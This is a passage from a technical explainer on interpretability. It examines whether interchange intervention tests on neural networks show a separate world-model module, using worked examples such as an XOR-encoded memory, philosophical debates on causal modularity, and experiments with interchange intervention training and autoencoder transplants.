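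## Whether passing the test shows a separate module

A system can pass every swap without entering an abnormal state and still have its variables thoroughly mixed together. People often picture a world model as a separate module that someone could consult, repair or remove without disrupting the rest of the system. Researchers use "module" in at least four senses, and whether an interchange test supports this picture depends on the sense.

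| Sense | What it requires | In the two-door regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Independent setting | We can set each variable without changing the others | We can set the belief and the goal in any combination |
| Independent mechanisms | We can change how one variable gets its value while the functions for the others stay the same | Correcting how the tally counts leaves the rule for acting on it alone |
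| Separate part | A distinct piece of the system holds the variable and has a narrow interface with the rest | One register holds the tally and passes on nothing else |
| Reuse | The same part serves several tasks | The tally guides the regulator under both goals |

An interchange test bears directly on independent setting, but only partly on the other three.

### Operations that behave like settings

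Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define independent setting by how operations combine. Fixing variables at constant values follows two rules. If we set two different variables, the order makes no difference, and if we set the same variable twice, only the later setting counts. A collection of operations is an *intervention algebra* if the operations combine in the same way as constant settings of some list of variables. Flipping a switch breaks the second rule, because a second flip undoes the first.

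The variables need not have separate places in the system. One of their examples concerns the digits of a number. Suppose a register holds 347. We can set its tens digit to 9 by adding 50 and its units digit to 2 by subtracting 5. The amounts depend on the number already there, but we reach 392 in either order, and setting a digit again replaces its earlier value. So we can set the digits independently even if the register stores the number in binary, with no separate part for each digit.

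Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call variables of this kind *modular features* if an invertible recoding of the system gives access to them. They made the definition permissive so that the theory would not rule out useful ways of dividing up a network, and they leave the question of which divisions are useful to experiment.

### Changing one mechanism and leaving the rest

Philosophers of causation have argued about modularity in a different sense, which requires that we can replace the function for one variable in a causal model and leave all the other functions intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an ideal intervention as "surgical", meaning that if the effect changes, it changes only because the cause did. Giving patients a useless drug fails this standard if the act of treatment helps them through a placebo effect.

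Daniel Hausman and James Woodward based an argument for the causal Markov condition on this principle. Under that condition, roughly, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects give more information about it. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replied that many causal systems are not modular. She distinguished two versions of modularity. In the first, a new law could fix the value of an effect while every other law stayed the same. In the second, each effect has a cause of its own that can change it without changing anything else. She argued mainly against the second, but also saw no grounds for assuming that the first always holds.

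Cartwright's main example is a toaster in which a moving lever pushes the rack open and also breaks the electrical circuit. A bolt holds the rack to the lever, so nothing in a working toaster can move the rack alone, yet the lever's movement causes the rack's movement. She treats the bolt as part of the reason the toaster obeys its causal laws, rather than as a further cause at work under those laws. She also considers a bomb that cannot be defused and a device sealed so tightly that reaching one step in its chain of causes would disturb every step. If modularity were universal, she argues, we would have to say either that such devices are impossible or that their steps do not cause one another.

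Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument and reconstructed it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still considered the proof invalid. She also objected that its premise is only that a relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, not that we can use causes to manipulate their effects.

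An engineer can rewrite the function of any single unit in a neural network and leave the other units as they were. But changing the function of one high-level variable that the units carry may also change the functions of others. An interchange test replaces a variable's function with a constant for one run. If the test succeeds, the rest of the system can work with the imposed value. We still don't know whether someone could give the variable a new working function, for example after its sensors change, without disturbing the other variables.

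### A world model with its own interface

Wentworth, whose theorem ties a regulator's memory to the posterior, gives a more concrete picture of a module in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. He describes an agent with two subsystems. A search process takes in a goal and returns a plan, and a world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. The goal may refer to things in the world model. Each subsystem interacts with everything else only through these inputs and outputs, which form a *Markov blanket*. This means that, given what passes through the interface, the rest of the system gives no further information about the inside of the subsystem. A cosmic ray that occasionally flips a bit does not break the separation, because it carries no information.

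Wentworth is looking for a theorem showing that robustly successful agents very probably have this structure. He does not count results about behaviour alone, and he includes the good regulator theorem among these.

A comment on the post describes an agent that might succeed without the structure. The agent starts with a plan and samples candidate world models. It scores each candidate by how well it fits the evidence, adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one in proportion to its score, and repeats the process many times. The commenter argues that the plan should end up the same as if the agent had first calculated a probability for every candidate, even though the agent never stores those probabilities or even a best candidate. This method needs more computation, so the most efficient agents may still keep modelling and planning separate.

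We can test part of Wentworth's picture the way we tested mediation, by changing the observations while holding fixed everything a supposed world model outputs. In the sampling agent, it is hard to say what to hold fixed, because the evidence shapes the plan through thousands of small adjustments. Even a part that passes this test may be spread across a whole layer and entangled with other variables.

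### A memory that mixes two variables

Suppose a new regulator has to store two facts. S1 is 1 if the prize is behind the left door and 0 if it is behind the right. S2 is 1 if the prize is large and 0 if it is small. The regulator reads both without error. It uses S1 to choose which door to open and S2 to choose which box to bring. It stores the facts in two binary units, u1 = S1 XOR S2 and u2 = S2, and recovers S1 as u1 XOR u2 when it acts.

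| Prize | S1 | S2 | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, large | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| left, small | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| left, large | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The obvious hypothesis, that u1 holds the location and u2 the size, fails the test. Suppose we copy u1 from a run in which the facts are (1, 1) into a run in which they are (0, 0). If the hypothesis were correct, the regulator would now open the left door. But u1 is 0 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the regulator opens the right door. Across all pairs of runs, copying u1 has the predicted effect only when the prize has the same size in both. This is true of 8 of the 16 pairs, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 50%. Copying u2 does no better, because it changes the box as intended but also switches the door whenever the sizes differ.

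With an alignment map that recodes the memory as v1 = u1 XOR u2 and v2 = u2, v1 equals S1, v2 equals S2, and every swap gives the action the hypothesis predicts. But in the original units, we cannot set S1 without looking at u2. To set S1 to 0, we copy the current value of u2 into u1, and to set it to 1, we copy the opposite value. To set S2 without disturbing S1, we set u2 and, if its value changes, flip u1 as well.

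These operations still combine like ordinary settings, so setting S1 and S2 in either order gives the same result. Suppose both facts and both units start at 0. Setting S1 to 1 takes the units to (1, 0), and then setting S2 to 1 takes them to (0, 1). In the opposite order, the units pass through (1, 1) and also end at (0, 1).

### Which recodings keep the variables apart

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* uses the same XOR map as an illustration. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) determine exactly which recodings are guaranteed to keep variables separate. They start with a low-level model whose variables fall into blocks, and an exact constructive abstraction that computes one high-level variable from each block. They then recode the low-level state with an invertible map and ask whether two properties survive. The first is that each high-level variable depends only on its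 own group of coordinates. The second is that setting a high-level variable means fixing its group at constant values, whatever state the system is in.

Their theorem gives the largest class of recodings that preserve both properties for every constructive abstraction built on the blocks. Each recoding in this class applies an invertible recoding within each block, then permutes the coordinates. The permutation can move a coordinate only to a position with the same possible values, and the record of which coordinates belong to which variable must change to match.

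These recodings are safe because they never mix blocks. We can still read a high-level variable by finding its coordinates, undoing the recoding within that block and applying the old map. Zaghw and colleagues prove that no other recoding is always safe by using a high-level model that discards nothing, so each of its variables is the complete value of one block. If a recoding preserves this abstraction, we can recover each original block from a single new group. Two different values of that group cannot represent the same block value, because one original state would then have two recoded states, and the recoding would not be a function. Each new group is therefore an invertible recoding of one old block, so the whole recoding belongs to the class.

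Some ambiguities about how a variable is encoded therefore don't affect claims about modules. Storing log odds instead of a posterior recodes the variable within its block of units, as does rotating two units that belong to the same variable. But distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a whole layer, which usually mixes coordinates across blocks, however we divide the units. If two variables have separate coordinates only after such a rotation, we cannot conclude that they have separate units.

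Every invertible recoding, even one outside the class, preserves exact agreement between the two models if we translate the interventions along with the states. In the XOR memory, "set S1 to 0" becomes "copy u2 into u1", and the results still agree. But the variables no longer have separate groups of units, and setting one no longer means writing in a constant.

Two high-level variables may stay separate even when the low-level variables beneath them are mixed. Take four binary variables in two blocks, X1 with X2 and X3 with X4, and let each high-level variable record whether the two members of its block differ. Replacing X1 with X1 XOR X3, and X2 with X2 XOR X3, mixes the blocks. But X3 flips either both X1 and X2 or neither, so the new values differ exactly when the old ones did, and the high-level model still holds. A more detailed model that needed X1 itself would fail, because the first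 two coordinates no longer determine X1. If they are now (1, 0), X1 could be 1 with X3 at 0, or 0 with X3 at 1.

The theorem applies to deterministic models and to interventions on whole blocks. It also takes the blocks and the exact abstraction as given, so it does not help find them in a trained network.

### Modularity of the system or of the description

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a recipe such as "copy u2 into u1" does not count against implementation. They point out that after any invertible recoding, the operations that set the new variables form an intervention algebra. These operations therefore give us "suitably modular" control, because we can set one variable without changing the others.

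This is true of every invertible recoding of every system. The XOR memory has the property in both codings, and so does the circuit M*, whatever its gates do. Since no system could lack the property, having it is not evidence of how a particular system is built. A pass is informative because the system's behaviour after each setting matches the high-level model, and even this match is informative only if there are limits on the map.

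However, the choice of description is not entirely ours. Experimenters intervene through alignment maps, but wear, damage and further training act directly on a system's units and connections. If a fault flips u1, the regulator opens the wrong door but brings the right box, and if a fault flips u2, it gets both wrong. In a regulator with one unit for each fact, either fault would cause only one mistake. The two regulators pass exactly the same interchange tests under a suitable recoding, but they break down differently. Similarly, if a register holds 7 in binary and a fault turns on the bit worth 8, the number becomes 15 and both decimal digits change.

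An intervention algebra on recoded variables thus shows that the description, together with the operations someone can carry out, is modular. The system itself is also modular if the processes that ordinarily change it can change one variable at a time. A modular description may be enough for a researcher who steers a network by computer and can apply any recoding. It isn't enough for someone who wants to know what will fail together or what further training will disturb.

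### Why swapping one variable at a time is not enough

When we swap a single variable, the others take the values that follow from the base input, so the test in effect uses a high-level model with only one internal variable. Passing it for S1 and then for S2 does not show what happens when we set both at once.

Suppose a cautious regulator stores the location in one unit and the size in another, but also keeps a log of its readings. It acts on the two units unless both disagree with the log, in which case it acts on the log. If we swap either unit alone, at most one disagrees, so the regulator does what the model predicts. If we copy both from a (1, 1) run into a (0, 0) run, it acts on the log, opens the right door and brings the small box. With one source for the location and another for the size, there are 64 combinations of base and sources, and the prediction fails in the 16 where both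 values change. IIA is therefore 75% for double swaps, compared with 100% for each single swap.

Testing each variable on its own can also miss an overlap. If researchers run DAS once for S1 and again for S2, the two searches may find overlapping coordinates. Each variable then passes in the coordinates found for it, although there may be no single recoding that gives the two variables separate coordinates.

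The values in a double swap should come from different sources. If we copy both units of the XOR memory from one source, the regulator acts as it did in the source run, because we have replaced its whole memory. The swap succeeds however the memory mixes the two facts, just as the two-door regulator's whole memory passes the test for the posterior. Using two sources exposes the mixture. If we take u1 from a (1, 1) run and u2 from a (0, 0) run, the hypothesis that the units hold the facts separately predicts the left door and the small box. But both copied values are 0, so the regulator opens the right door instead.

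Success on double swaps is good evidence that imposed values combine as the high-level model predicts, but not evidence of separate parts, since the XOR memory also passes every double swap once we have recoded it. Researchers usually have to test a sample of double swaps, because even 1,000 possible inputs give a billion combinations of a base with two sources.

### Training the structure in

Researchers can also train a network to have separate variables instead of searching for them afterwards. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced *interchange intervention training* for this purpose. The researcher chooses a high-level model and assigns each of its variables to particular units. At each step the network runs on a base input with one variable's units taken from a source, and training adjusts the weights to bring the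 output closer to the high-level model's answer. The loss is

Σ Loss(N(b, G ← s), H(b, V ← s)), summed over bases b and sources s,

where N and H are again the outputs of the network and the high-level model after the swap. DAS uses the same kind of loss to train the alignment map. Interchange intervention training instead fixes the location in advance and changes the network. The correction flows back through both runs, so weights that come before the swap receive one update for the base and another for the source.

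If the loss for a variable falls to zero, the high-level model with that variable is an abstraction of the network. But Geiger and colleagues trained each variable separately and let the input determine the others, so this guarantee does not extend to swapping two variables at once.

Their smallest example is a network that reports whether two inputs are both true. One hidden unit is 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2, the other is 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2, and the network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs, but 6 of the 32 swaps fail, so its IIA is 81.25%. For example, taking the first unit from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) should produce "true", but the sum is only 0.95, so the network answers "false". A single training update raised IIA to 100%. The two weights of 0.05 remained, so each unit still varies slightly with the other input, but the network passes because this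 variation is too small to change its answer.

A larger experiment also bears on reuse. The network sees four handwritten digits arranged in a square. It has to name the top-right digit if the top-left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The training images left out certain digits in certain places, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, so that the test would require new combinations. Geiger and colleagues assigned each quarter of an early layer to the digit in that quarter of the image. They swapped activity both within the same quarter and between different quarters. For example, after a swap from the bottom left to the top right, the later layers had to treat the activity for a bottom-left 2 as a top-right 2, which requires them to read the same code in both places.

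| Training | Correct answers on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping quarters | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange training, same quarter only | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| Interchange training, between quarters too | 93.93% | 94.85% |

After ordinary training, IIA was 88.80% on the training images. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, which keeps information from different parts of an image separate. The separation did not carry over to new combinations until training included swaps of internal state between quarters. Swapping quarters of the images themselves worked nearly as well, so much of the benefit may come from showing the network the missing combinations.

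In another of their experiments, BERT had to judge how two sentences are related, and its good performance did not depend on the structure. When trained with extra examples made by exchanging phrases between sentences, it solved the task perfectly but had a very low IIA. Interchange training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%, provided that the variable was assigned to the middle layers or later.

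Training a network to have this structure does not ensure that the structure holds everywhere. Geiger and colleagues trained a third network, which followed commands in a grid world, to store the vertical and horizontal distances to its target in separate halves of a 100-number state. On a test with action sequences of new lengths, the best version gave exactly the predicted sequence after only 8.49% of swaps.

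An ordinary interchange test gives little evidence about reuse, because it puts the copied activity back in the same place and usually in the same task. Copying activity between tasks is more informative. Copying the two-door regulator's tally between runs with different goals is a limited version of this. But two tasks can use the same algorithm without sharing the part that implements it, as the differing subspaces in the study of characters' beliefs suggest.

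### Damage, retraining and transplants

Damaging a unit can provide evidence of a separate part that swapping values cannot. If one part of the regulator holds the location and another the size, damage to the first should impair only the choice of door, and damage to the second only the choice of box. We need both results to show that the parts are separate. If we fix u1 in the XOR memory at 0, and the four combinations of facts are equally common, the regulator opens the correct door half the time but always brings the correct box. On its own, this would suggest that u1 is a module for location. But if we fix u2 at 0 instead, the regulator gets each choice right only half the time, and no damage to a single unit impairs only the choice of box.

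We also have to damage units or connections. If we instead recode the memory and delete v2, we impair only the choice of box, but we have used the alignment map to keep the damage from affecting the door. Damage can also remove something more general than the variable of interest, as may have happened when Yavuz set units of a language model to zero.

Selective retraining would test for independent mechanisms. Suppose someone reverses the labels on the size sensor, so that a reading of "large" now means a small prize. In a regulator with one unit for each fact, correcting the size unit is enough. In the XOR memory, correcting u2 alone gives the right box but sends the regulator to the wrong door every time, because u1 still depends on the old label. We would have to correct u1 too, or leave the memory alone and change the rule for choosing a box. To run the equivalent experiment on a trained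 network, we would teach it something new about one variable, then measure how much worse it used the others.

Transplanting a world model into another system of the same kind would test whether it communicates with the rest of its system only through a few well-defined exchanges. If it does, it should work in the new system once we translate the code used in those exchanges. Zaghw and colleagues ran a related experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress an observation and then reconstruct it. Each observation consisted of ten numbers generated from two pairs of hidden numbers. Each autoencoder compressed the observation into two blocks, passed each block through its own decoder, and added the two outputs to reconstruct the observation. Of the ten networks trained alongside a reference network, four reconstructed observations accurately enough to use.

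Zaghw and colleagues edited a block in the reference network to set one hidden number to a chosen value. They translated the edited block into another network's code, substituted it for the corresponding block there, and compared the reconstruction with the observation that the chosen value should produce. The error was 0.9 to 1.2% of the variance in the observations, compared with 0.7% for the same edits in the reference network. The edits had almost exactly the intended effect across networks that had learned their codes independently. But the design had given every network separate blocks from the start, and the researchers moved only a value between networks. A full transplant would also move the part that computes the value and check that the receiving network could use it.
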